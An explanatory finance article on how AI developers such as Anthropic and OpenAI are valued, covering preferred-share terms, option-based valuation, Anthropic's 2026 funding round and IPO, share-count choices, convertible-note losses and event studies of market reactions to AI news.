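A company's charter sets the rights of each kind of share. Many US start-ups adapt the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body.

The most common right is the liquidation preference. If someone buys Larch or Larch closes down, the new investors can take back their $100 million before common shareholders get anything. Instead, they can convert their preferred shares into common ones and take 10% of the proceeds. They will convert only if the price is above $1 billion, when 10% is worth more than $100 million.

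| Price paid for Larch | Investors receive | Per preferred share | Per common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $5.00 | $0 |
| $300 million | $100 million | $10.00 | $2.22 |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $3 billion | $300 million | $30.00 | $30.00 |

If the company sells for $300 million, the investors, who own a tenth of the shares, get a third of the money. The founder with 45 million shares gets $100 million, although her stake was worth $450 million at the round's price.

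Some investors negotiate stronger terms, such as participating preferred shares, which let them take their money back and then share in the rest. If Larch sold for $1 billion, they would get $190 million, leaving $9.00 for each common share. With a preference of twice their investment instead, they would get $200 million, leaving $8.89. Seniority decides which investors get paid first. If earlier investors also had a $50 million preference and Larch sold for $100 million, senior new investors would take all of it. If the two groups ranked equally, the new investors would get about $67 million and the earlier investors about $33 million.

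Investors usually also have protection against a later round at a lower price, which lets each preferred share convert into more common shares. The usual formula lowers the price at which they convert:

new conversion price = old price × (A + B) / (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the later round, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it actually bought. If Larch later raised $100 million at $5 a share, the conversion price would fall from $10 to $9.17, and the investors' 10 million shares would convert into 10.9 million. Other existing holders would own 74.4% of Larch, compared with 75% without the adjustment. A harsher version, the full ratchet, would cut the conversion price to $5 and leave the other existing holders with 69.2%.

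Preferred shares normally convert into common shares when a company lists, which ends their liquidation preference. Some investors therefore ask for a guaranteed return at listing. The payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 in 2014 and promised those buyers a 20% gain if it went public. It listed a year later at $9, so each of their shares converted into about two common shares, together worth $18.56. The extra shares came at the expense of Square's other shareholders. Investors can also demand a veto over any listing below the price they paid, and may agree to one in exchange for extra shares.

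### Anthropic's terms before it listed

Anthropic's investors had simple terms. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, lists a liquidation preference of one times the money invested for each series, with all series ranking equally. The shares were non-participating and converted one for one into common shares. They carried a 6% dividend that did not accumulate if undeclared, and the page lists no guaranteed return if the company went public.

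Anthropic's May 2026 price was $589.01 a share, which implies about 1.64 billion fully diluted shares. Investors bought 101 million shares at that price, for $59.5 billion. The rest of the $65 billion that Forge lists went into shares priced at $20.93 and $50.48, which were probably for holders of old convertible notes. If so, the investors who paid the full price in May got 6.2% of the company, not the 6.7% calculated from the announced total.

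If another company had bought Anthropic soon after the round, these terms would have divided the proceeds roughly as follows, ignoring what staff pay to exercise options.

| Price paid for Anthropic | Per share bought in May | Per common share | Price divided by all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $589 | $74 | $122 |
| $500 billion | $589 | $287 | $305 |
| $965 billion | $589 | $589 | $589 |
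| $2 trillion | $1,221 | $1,221 | $1,221 |

At a value of $500 billion, common shareholders would get only 6% less than under an equal split, because the preferences were small relative to the company's value. At $200 billion they would get 40% less, because investors from February 2026 and September 2025 would also do better by taking their money back.

### Estimating the value of a common share

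Suppose Larch will soon sell for either $60 million or $1.4 billion, with equal probability. A preferred share then pays $6 or $14, an average of $10, which is what the investors paid. A common share pays nothing or $14, an average of $7. Larch is worth $730 million on average, so the $1 billion headline is 37% too high.

Real companies have many possible outcomes, and analysts handle them by treating each kind of share as a set of options. A call option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price, and it is worth nothing at the end if the market price is lower. If V is Larch's sale price in millions of dollars:

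all preferred shares = V − max(V − 100, 0) + 0.1 × max(V − 1,000, 0)

all common shares = max(V − 100, 0) − 0.1 × max(V − 1,000, 0)

Each "max" term is the payoff of a call option on Larch. Standard option formulas calculate what each payoff is worth today from the company's current value, the time until the sale, the interest rate and the volatility, which is how widely the company's value swings in a year. The preferred shares just sold for $100 million, so the analyst looks for the company value at which the formulas give that figure for those shares.

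Assuming a sale in four years, a 2.5% interest rate and 90% volatility, Larch is worth about $608 million and a common share is worth about $5.64. The headline figure is 64% above the $608 million.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, applied a fuller model of this kind to 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took each company's terms from its legal filings and valued every class of share separately. On average, the headline valuation was 48% above fair value, and common shares were overvalued by 56%. The headline was more than double the fair value for 14 companies, and 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion at fair value.

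Much of the gap came from strong protections for recent investors. Gornall and Strebulaev found that these investors were guaranteed a return at listing in 15% of the companies, could veto a listing at a lower price in 24%, and had seniority over all other investors in 30%.

### How far the result applies to AI developers

The gap depends heavily on how investors expect to get their money out. The 64% estimate for Larch assumes that another company will buy it, so the preference always applies. If there were instead a 75% chance that Larch would list and all its preferred shares would convert, whatever the price, the gap would shrink to about 11%. But companies rarely list when they are doing badly, which is when the preference matters. A sale or a closure is more likely then, so the true gap is probably between 11% and 64%.

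If volatility is 50% instead of 90%, the first Larch estimate falls to $537 million, which makes the headline figure 86% too high. The gap widens because a large gain is less likely, so more of the $10 price pays for the right to get the money back.

The method also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares. That is doubtful when the investor is a supplier that expects to profit from the company's spending, or when a few optimists set the price. If they overpaid, the headline figure is further above fair value than the option calculation shows.

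The case for applying a 48% correction to Anthropic is weak. Its stated terms were simple, and hardly any company could have bought it for hundreds of billions of dollars. A listing was the obvious way for investors to sell, and it came less than six months after the May round. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of share with a claim to its cash, Class A and Class N. Both have the same economic rights, so public buyers no longer rank behind earlier investors. Before the listing, May's buyers still had some protection that staff did not, because a collapse in demand for AI could have stopped the company from going public.

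Outsiders know much less about other developers. Even Anthropic's agreements on investors' rights and voting were not public in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company's charter and was written before its listing. Outsiders know about Amazon's right to buy OpenAI shares at a fixed price because Amazon, a listed company, had to disclose it.

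Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, may have the widest gap between its headline valuation and what its shares are worth. The headline figure is calculated as if every share were worth the same, but if the company gave up its research with money left over, investors with an ordinary liquidation preference would get their investment back before its founders and staff received anything.

### Which shares to count

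Even when all shares have equal rights, people can disagree about how many there are. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 for its IPO. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) observed in *How to Read an AI Headline* that headlines that day gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion.

The smaller figures used outstanding shares, meaning those already issued or about to be. The $1.02 trillion that The Straits Times reported at the top of the range implies about 13.1 billion shares. The larger figures used the fully diluted count, about 18 billion. The difference consists of stock options and restricted shares, according to *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026). Options let staff buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted shares normally become theirs only if they stay long enough.

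| Share price | 13.08 billion shares | 18.01 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | $916 billion | $1.26 trillion |
| $74 | $968 billion | $1.33 trillion |
| $78 | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |

Moving from the bottom to the top of the price range adds 11% to the valuation, while switching to the wider count adds 38%.

The same choice of which shares to count explains why reports after the first day of trading gave both $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026), about 300 million more than the 825 million in its filing, which raises the narrow count to about 13.4 billion. The $1.75 trillion figure, from ABC News, implies a count of about 18 billion.

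A funding-round valuation and a stock market one may therefore not be comparable. The stock market value of $1.02 trillion looks like a 6% rise from May's funding-round valuation of $965 billion. On a fully diluted basis the rise was 46%, although part of that is the new money raised at the listing. Comparing share prices avoids both problems. The fully diluted share count rose from 1.64 billion in May to 18 billion in November, about what a ten-for-one share split and the new shares would produce. If that is the explanation, the May price was $58.90 after adjusting for the split, and the $78 price was 32% higher.

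Ownership percentages also depend on how many shares are counted. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus as giving Amazon 14.6% of the outstanding shares and Google 13.4%. With a count of 18 billion shares, Amazon's stake is about 11%.

A share count close to the wider one gives a better estimate of what one share is worth, because staff who hold shares will receive part of any cash the company pays out. Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion comes to $82 a share on 18 billion shares and $113 on 13.1 billion. A buyer who used the narrow count would have thought the listing price of $83 was a bargain, when it was about equal to Damodaran's value per share on the wider count.

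The wider count slightly overstates the effect of options, because staff have to pay for their shares. Suppose Larch's staff can buy 10 million shares at $2 each. They would pay Larch $20 million, enough to buy back 2 million shares at $10, so the options add a net 8 million shares. Some staff will also leave before their awards become theirs. But the count leaves out any awards Anthropic makes in the future.

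Revenue multiples also depend on which share count is used. Dina reports that run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, up from $65 billion in July. At $78 a share, Anthropic was priced at 17 times the October figure on the wider count and 13 times on the narrow one. The $1.5 trillion offer price is 18.5 times October's run-rate revenue and 23 times July's.

### The $80.7 billion loss

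Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, Nolan attributes $72.4 billion to the increased value of its convertible notes.

Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon had put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes from 2023 to 2025. The notes could become shares at prices far below the later market price, so Anthropic's rising valuation gave it a paper loss, as in the earlier example of Larch's notes.

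Forge's list provides a check on the size of that loss. It includes 163 million shares from May 2026, priced at $20.93 and $50.48. The $50.48 price is 90% of the $56.09 that investors paid in March 2025, and holders of convertible notes often get a similar discount. At February's price of $259.14, the shares would have been worth $42.3 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its notes at $42.2 billion using the February valuation, so the shares are very probably Amazon's.

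Anthropic's share price rose from $140.97 in the September 2025 round to $589.01 in the May 2026 round. On 163 million shares, that is a gain of $73.2 billion, close to the $72.4 billion charge. The match may be partly coincidence, since Anthropic may not have used the September price in its end-of-2025 accounts, and other investors may also have held notes.

The charge is a poor measure of how the business performed, because it grew when the business did well. If investors had halved their valuation of Anthropic, the notes would have lost value and Anthropic would have recorded a gain. The charge also used no cash. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. By comparison, its reported net losses for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about $123 billion.

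Because of the notes, other shareholders own less of Anthropic than they would if Amazon had paid the May price. That dilution comes from deals Anthropic made between 2023 and 2025, and the fully diluted count already includes the shares. Subtracting the $72.4 billion from the company's value as well would count the dilution twice. In the third quarter the net loss was about $23 billion and the operating loss was $567 million, so the notes probably kept rising in value. They became shares at the listing, which ends the charge.

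The operating result is a better guide to the business. The operating loss of $693 million was about a third of the $2.1 billion loss in the same months of 2025, although revenue had grown more than thirteenfold. Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, about 10% of revenue, which excludes share-based pay and charitable gifts.

An investor who relies on the adjusted profit and counts only outstanding shares when valuing Anthropic ignores the cost of staff shares in both the profit and the valuation. The 4.9 billion options and restricted shares in the wider count would be worth about $409 billion at the offer price, before subtracting what staff must pay to exercise their options.

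## How prices are revised between rounds and at a stock market listing

Every trade on a stock exchange gives a company a new price. Shares in private companies change hands rarely, so a private valuation can stay the same for months while the business changes. OpenAI's official price stayed at $852 billion from the end of March 2026 until November, while its yearly sales rate rose from about $24 billion to at least $40 billion.

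### New rounds and sales of existing shares

A new funding round usually gives the best evidence of a private company's value, because the lead investors see confidential accounts and risk large sums. Investors call a round at a lower price than the previous one a down round. The Swedish payments company Klarna raised money at a valuation of $45.6 billion in June 2021 and at $6.7 billion in July 2022, a fall of 85%. Shares in listed payments companies had been falling for most of that year, while Klarna's official valuation stayed at its peak until the new round.

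Companies try hard to avoid down rounds, which demoralize staff and can trigger earlier investors' protections against lower prices. Suppose a Larch preferred share with the usual rights is now worth only $7. Investors might still pay $10 if Larch promised them twice their money back before common shareholders got anything. The headline valuation would not fall, even though the common shares had lost value. A company that has never had a down round may therefore still be worth less than its last valuation.

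In a tender offer, a company organises a sale of existing shares, usually by its staff, at a set price, and receives no money itself. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in its March 2025 funding round and $852 billion in the round a year later. The buyers in the tender offer included SoftBank and T. Rowe Price, which knew the company well.

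The price in a tender offer is fairly good evidence of a company's value, but it comes from a small sale. OpenAI's staff sold 1.3% of the company to buyers OpenAI had accepted, so most people who might have paid a different price could not bid. The sellers also had reasons to accept a low price, since someone with nearly all their wealth in one company may sensibly take $9 for a share they believe is worth $10.

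A secondary sale is a sale of existing shares between holders. Former employees and early investors often sell this way, through brokers or marketplaces such as Forge. The company can usually refuse the transfer or buy the shares at the price the buyer offered. Buyers rarely see the company's confidential accounts.

Suppose a former Larch employee sells 50,000 shares at $14 each. A journalist could then report that Larch is valued at $1.4 billion, based on one keen buyer's payment of $700,000. Asking prices are weaker evidence, because nobody has paid them.

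### Pooled stakes, tokens and bets on a listing

Many people who want shares in a private company cannot get them directly, so they buy part of a fund whose manager says it owns some. The fund is often a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one investment. Its investors own part of the vehicle and depend on its manager. Sometimes the vehicle owns only part of another vehicle, which charges its own fees.

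Fees make the price of a pooled stake a misleading guide to a company's value. Suppose a manager buys Larch shares at $10, charges investors $10.50 for each, and keeps 20% of any gain above $10. If the shares reach $15, an investor gets back $14, a gain of 33%, while a direct owner gains 50%. Multiplying $10.50 by Larch's 100 million shares gives $1.05 billion, but $50 million of that comes from the manager's markup.

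Scarcity can distort the price much more. Destiny Tech100, a listed fund with stakes in SpaceX and other private companies, traded at around $100 a share in April 2024, when its holdings were worth about $5 a share according to its latest accounts. Anyone could buy the fund's shares on an exchange, but nobody could easily create more of them or swap them for SpaceX stock, so their price could stay far above the value of the holdings.

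Unofficial tokens have the same weakness. These are digital assets that trade around the clock, and their issuers say that shares or pooled stakes back them. Buyers get no votes, and whether they have any claim on the company depends on what the issuer really owns.

Anthropic warned in May 2026 about unauthorised sales of its shares. When a company's rules void any transfer it has not approved, a buyer may have only a claim against the seller. If a Larch share is worth $10 and the holder of a token tied to that share has a 30% chance of getting nothing, the token is worth about $7. A warning can therefore lower a token's price without changing anyone's forecast of the company's profits. The token's price is a poor measure of the company's value both before and after the warning.

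Prediction markets let people bet on a listing. A contract might pay $1 if Larch is worth more than $2 billion at the end of its first trading day. If the contract sells for 40 cents, traders think the chance is roughly 40%. Such markets can be accurate when many informed people trade, but a few large bets can move the price when there is little trading.

Before Anthropic's shares began trading, dealers also took orders for them in a grey market. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this market implied a 27% jump from the offer price of $83, to about $105. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so the forecast was 5% below the opening price and 8% above the closing price. That is a good result for an unofficial market, but its traders already had most of the important information, including the company's published accounts.

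### How one price reaches other accounts

Mutual funds let investors buy in and cash out every day, so they must value all their private shares daily. This value, called a mark, should equal the share's fair value, which the fund manager has to estimate because private shares have no market price.

In *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (2023), Vikas Agarwal, Brad Barber and colleagues found that funds changed their reported marks only every two and a half quarters on average, and that fund managers could value the same company differently. Funds revised their marks sharply when a company held a new funding round.

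The delay can move money between a fund's investors. Anthropic's share price rose 127%, from $259.14 in February 2026 to $589.01 in May. A fund with 4% of its assets in Anthropic, still valued at the February price, would have gained about 5% at once when it adopted the May price. Someone who expected the round could have bought into the fund the day before and taken part of that gain from people who had held the fund for years.

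The study also suggests that marks may not be separate opinions. If ten funds value Anthropic at $589.01 a share in June, they are probably all copying the price from the May round. A mark that changes between rounds is more informative to outsiders, because the manager must have reacted to something else, such as falling prices for similar listed companies.

Large companies also record gains on their stakes in private companies. Under US accounting rules, a company can keep such shares at their original cost until someone trades the same or similar ones. It then adjusts the value and includes the change in its net profit. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, which had raised money at a $183 billion valuation that September. Alphabet reported an $8 billion gain on an unnamed private company in the first quarter of 2025, when Anthropic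 had also completed a round.

Amazon updated the value of its convertible notes in Anthropic each quarter but kept the change out of net profit until the notes became shares, so the timing of its reported profits did not always match Anthropic's rounds. None of these gains brought in cash or came from sales to customers.

The listing makes such gains larger and more frequent, because the owner of a listed share values it at its market price at the end of every quarter. At Anthropic's market value of $1.58 trillion on 3 December, Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $231 billion and Google's 13.4% about $212 billion. A 10% fall in Anthropic's shares over a quarter could reduce Amazon's and Google's pre-tax profits by more than $20 billion each, even if their own businesses did well.

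### From the May round to an offer price

Anthropic sent US regulators its draft filing on 1 June, four days after announcing the round that valued it at $965 billion. It had not yet decided the price or the number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). By August, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, the target valuation was $2 trillion, and by autumn the figure under discussion was about $1.5 trillion.

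Investors could question Anthropic well before it set a price. Wealth Professional relayed reports that they had asked the finance chief, Krishna Rao, about competition, pressure on margins from open-source models, and the effects of a slowdown in data centres. Executives argued that better models would let Anthropic keep charging a premium. The investors' questions were mainly about the cash margin and how long fast growth would last, which have some of the largest effects on a revenue multiple.

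On 10 November Anthropic published a price range of $70 to $78 a share. A roadshow usually follows, in which managers present the company to large investors in meetings and on video. The banks running the sale keep an order book, a record of how many shares each investor wants and at what price.

Suppose Larch later decides to list. It offers 10 million new shares at $18 to $21 each, and its banks collect these orders:

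| Price per share | Shares investors would buy at that price |
|---|---|
| $18 | 34 million |
| $21 | 19 million |
| $23 | 13 million |
| $25 | 10 million |
| $27 | 6 million |

Based on the orders, the highest price that would sell every share is $25. The banks might still advise $22, which is above the range. Investors often ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction, so some might withdraw their orders at $25 if the banks tried to fill them. At $22, Larch raises $220 million instead of $250 million. If the shares then trade at $25 on the first day, the buyers gain 14%.

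Strong demand let Anthropic raise both the price and the number of shares in its listing. It first offered 825 million shares (The New Indian Express, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), and on 18 November it priced 980 million at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). This raised the expected proceeds from about $61 billion, at the middle of the original price range, to $81 billion. Selling more shares normally requires a lower price, so demand must have been well above what the banks had assumed eight days earlier. Investors placed these orders although Nvidia had just lost its chief executive and many of them feared tighter regulation by the next Congress.

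Some listings also have cornerstone investors, who promise before the roadshow to buy a set amount, which reassures other investors. Anthropic's listing had a similar arrangement, in which seven companies that sell chips, memory or computing privately bought $26 billion of shares at the $83 offer price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

Suppliers can have reason to overpay for a customer's shares, but these seven paid the same price as everyone else. They may still have raised the price indirectly, because without them Anthropic would have had to sell 32% more shares to the public to raise the same amount.

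### How much Anthropic raised

News reports gave different totals because some left out the private sale and some appeared before the banks bought their extra shares. The figures in Anthropic's closing announcement of 20 November account for all these totals.

| What the total includes | Shares | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold to the public at pricing | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| The same, plus the private sale | 1,293 million | $107.3 billion |
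| Shares sold to the public, with the banks' extra shares | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Everything | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The last row is the total. About $2 billion of it went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, and Anthropic received the other $117.6 billion before fees.

Banks usually steady a new share's price by selling about 15% more shares than the company has issued, which here meant 147 million extra. If the price falls, they buy the missing shares on the exchange, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company at the offer price. Anthropic's shares rose on the first day, and the banks bought all 147 million from the company, so they probably had none left to buy on the exchange when the price dropped below $83 the following week.

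### The first day of trading

Trading on 19 November opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), the price fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17. By 12:17 pm in New York, people had traded 312 million shares, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. That is almost a third of the number sold to the public the night before, though some shares will have changed hands more than once.

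By the close, investors who received shares at $83 were up 17%, and those who bought at the first trade were down 13%. Individual investors could be in either group. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic had reserved up to 20% of the offering for them, but many could buy only once trading began.

A first-day gain of 17% is ordinary. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has tracked US listings for decades, puts the average since 1980 at about 19%. SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in June, was in line with that average. Constantin reported that it sold shares at $135, opened 11% higher and closed 19% higher. Its price rose by about 7% after the opening trade, whereas Anthropic's fell. Anthropic listed on a bad day for the market, when the Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.3%.

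Economists have several explanations for why companies sell shares so cheaply when they list. Kevin Rock argued in 1986 that less informed investors get few shares in the best listings and plenty in the worst, because informed investors buy only the good ones. The less informed will keep buying only if new shares are cheap on average. Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt argued in 1989 that large investors have no reason to reveal how much they would pay unless banks reward them with cheap shares. This fits the tendency of companies that price above their range to have larger first-day gains. Another explanation is that banks use cheap shares to reward investors who give them business all year.

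At the first day's closing price, the 1.127 billion public shares were worth $16 billion more than buyers had paid for them, a gap of only about 1.2% of the company's market value. Whether Anthropic sold the shares too cheaply also depends on the day used for comparison. By 24 November they had closed below $83, which suggests the offer price was not too low, but by 3 December they were 46% above it.

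### Trading since the listing

Anthropic's shares fell 13% on their second day of trading, to roughly $84.50 (Faisal, *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). They touched $73.85 the next week (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) before a long run of gains. They closed at $121.04 on 3 December (Morningstar, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026), nearly 50% above their lowest close. The next day they rose by more than 4% to another record while the Nasdaq-100 index fell 2.6% (trend.at, *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag*, 2026).

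The table follows one share through all of this, using the May price after the likely ten-for-one split.

| Date | Event | Price per share | Change since May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Funding round | $58.90 | |
| 10 November | Price range | $70–78 | +19% to +32% |
| 18 November | Offer price | $83 | +41% |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | +89% |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 | +65% |
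| 24 November | Lowest close | about $81 | +38% |
| 30 November | Close | $106.45 | +81% |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 | +106% |
| 4 December | Close | at least $125.90 | at least +114% |

EconoTimes gave $91.88 as the close on 4 December, which cannot be right if the shares closed at $121.04 the day before and then rose. It is almost certainly the close from 27 November, because a 15.9% gain from $91.88 gives $106.45, the price on the next trading day.

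A listed price comes from many more buyers than a funding round does, and they can all read the company's accounts, but it can still be imprecise. Between 24 November and 3 December, Anthropic's market value rose by more than $500 billion, over half of its valuation in May. It had published its third-quarter results before it listed, so new accounts cannot explain the rise. In the four-year calculation used earlier, a 50% increase would require buyers to expect 50% more cash in every future year, or to accept a return of about 9.6% a year instead of 12%. Investors can change their minds that much in a week, but the two prices were probably not both close to the company's true worth.

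Such swings happen partly because few of the shares can trade. The public bought about 9% of the outstanding shares, and most other holders have agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period after the listing. As a result, people who think the price is too high often have no shares they can sell. They could borrow shares to sell, hoping to buy them back for less, but borrowing can be expensive when few shares are available.

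The first lock-up ends on 15 December, when holders will be able to sell up to 303 million more shares, according to Faisal, which would increase the number available to trade by about 27%. Six days later Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, under a rule that admits large new companies after 15 trading days. Funds that copy the index must then buy the shares, whatever the price. Faisal cites an estimate that they will spend $4.6 billion, which at $121 a share would buy 38 million shares, about an eighth of the 303 million.

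Neither event changes how much cash Anthropic will earn, and traders know both dates in advance, so the price may already reflect them. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the same index in July.

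## How news about rivals and rules changes the price

A share's value is the cash its owner can expect, discounted for delay and risk. News such as an election result or a rival's new model can therefore change that value only by changing the company's expected revenue, the fraction of revenue it will keep as cash, its chance of surviving long enough to pay its owners, or the discount rate.

### What one piece of news is worth

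Suppose Larch's investors hear that a much larger company may launch a competing coding assistant. They see a 10% chance that this will cost Larch a quarter of its cash flow from 2030 onwards. In the forecast used earlier, that cash flow is worth $1,130 million today, so losing a quarter of it would lower Larch's value by $282 million. A 10% chance of that loss lowers the value by $28 million, or 28 cents on a $10 share.

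For a company with no early losses, the same news would lower the value by 2.5% (10% of 25%), or $24 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. Larch's value falls slightly more, by 2.8%, because its losses before 2030 stay the same.

Other news would change the price of a Larch share as follows:

| News | Input | Change in the $10 share |
|---|---|---|
| A rival takes 5% of Larch's sales from 2030 on | Revenue | −$0.56 |
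| Price cuts lower the cash margin from 30% to 28% | Margin | −$0.75 |
| The chance of failing and paying nothing rises by 5 percentage points | Survival | −$0.50 |
| Buyers require 12.5% a year instead of 12% | Discount rate | −$0.76 |

The last change lowers Larch's value more than the 10% chance of losing a quarter of the cash flow does, although it has nothing to do with Larch's business. It would also reduce the value of every other company whose profits are expected far in the future, which is one reason AI shares often fall together.

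A single piece of news can push two inputs in opposite directions. If Larch cuts its prices to match a rival, its margin falls but it may keep customers it would otherwise have lost.

### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news. The usual estimate of that expected return uses the whole market's return on the same day:

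abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b, the share's beta, is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The share's average daily return apart from the market is a, which is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from perhaps a year of daily prices before the event.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% while a broad index of US shares fell 1.45% (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*). If Nvidia's beta was 2, its expected return that day was −2.9% and its abnormal return was about −14%. This understates the effect of the news, because Nvidia's own loss of about $600 billion was roughly 1% of the value of all US shares and so caused most of the market fall that the formula subtracts.

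A researcher must also choose a window, the days over which to add up abnormal returns. A short window may miss trades by people who hear the news early or take days to understand it. A long window includes more unrelated news. Nvidia's shares might move 3% on an ordinary day, so a 2% abnormal return after one event is weak evidence that the event moved the price. Averaging over 30 separate events would reduce that noise to about 0.5%, which is why researchers prefer to study many similar events together.

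News that traders already expect moves the price less when it arrives. If they see a 70% chance that Larch's new rival will launch, the share trades at $8.03 beforehand. When the launch happens, the price falls by 85 cents to $7.18, so an event study would measure less than a third of the full $2.82 loss.

Private companies have no daily share price to study, and each substitute for one has a flaw. Amazon's share price reflects its stake in Anthropic, but a 10% fall in Anthropic's May valuation would have reduced the value of that stake by about $14 billion, less than 1% of Amazon's market value. Rivals' shares may rise on news that hurts the private company. Prices in secondary sales also reflect fees and the scarcity of shares. The next funding round gives a real price, but months of other news will have affected it too.

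### DeepSeek and the price of cheaper models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it, and the company said the model could do advanced tasks without the most advanced chips. Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need more and more of its chips, so the news lowered the revenue they expected it to earn. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value on 27 January, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then, according to Fortune (2025).

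Prices fell a week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the model's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. A study of only the days around the release would have found almost no reaction.

If investors thought cheap models might halve Nvidia's future cash flow, a 17% fall in its share price implies they saw a 34% chance of it. The shares rose by almost 9% the next day, cutting the implied chance to about 19%, and by June 2025 they were above their pre-shock price. Nvidia's net income rose from $73 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025 to $120 billion in the next. Many analysts had argued that cheaper AI would make people use much more of it, and Nvidia's sales fit that argument.

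The recovery does not prove that the first reaction was unreasonable. When there is a one-in-five chance of disaster, it is reasonable for investors to lower the price, even though the disaster will not happen four times out of five. The next day's rebound is better evidence of an overreaction, because little new information had come out overnight.

Companies that buy AI gained from the same news. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US companies with high exposure to generative AI earned an abnormal return 1.2% higher than those with low exposure. The effect was stronger for companies with tight finances and for companies with secrets to protect, which could run a free model on their own machines. For companies that sell access to models, a free rival mainly threatens their profit margins.

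The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026 was a second test. Between 15 and 17 July, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, and futures tied to the expected value of unlisted AI companies fell 1.8% for Anthropic and 5.0% for OpenAI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats these as raw returns, not as effects of the release. Companies were reporting earnings at the time, chip shares were falling in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Few people trade the futures, so the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may also be weak evidence about their prospects.

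### Office agents and software companies

In late January 2026 Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work on a user's computer. One of them reviewed contracts. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and shares in its rival RELX fell about 14%. Investors thought customers might soon pay less for such products.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) ran an event study of several Anthropic announcements between January and March, starting from a list of 32 companies. For each event, it added up abnormal returns from the day before to the day after. The clearest losses came around 24 February, in companies that earn money from the slow work of modernising old computer systems. The window for that event included 23 February, when IBM's shares fell about 13% after Anthropic described how Claude could update programs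 in COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use. Reactions varied across companies, and the paper presents its results as exploratory.

A fall in software companies' share prices is weak evidence of how much Anthropic gained. If a customer replaces a $100 software subscription with $20 of Claude usage, the software company loses $100 in revenue but Anthropic gains only $20. So the software company's lost revenue is an upper limit on Anthropic's extra revenue, except where agents do work that nobody had paid for before.

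Anthropic's own price did not change. On 12 February, nine days after the selloff, it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. That implies a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, the figure the press had reported in early January. Investors who thought the plugins had raised Anthropic's value could not push up a price that the lead investors had already agreed to.

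### One developer's accounts and another's price

In October 2026, before Anthropic published its third-quarter results, Bloomberg reported that the company's quarterly growth had slowed to about 45%. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell only about 4% as a result, because traders already knew its models had done poorly compared with OpenAI's for a few months.

The revenue-multiple formula shows roughly how small that change was. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, buyers needed sales to grow about 77% a year for four years, and at a price 4% lower they needed about 75%. Nobody had expected the second quarter's growth of 144% to continue, since four quarters at that rate would multiply sales by 35. The report also gave an adjusted operating margin of 11%, but Anthropic's November filing later put it at 15%, so some of the fall may have been a reaction to a figure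 that was too low.

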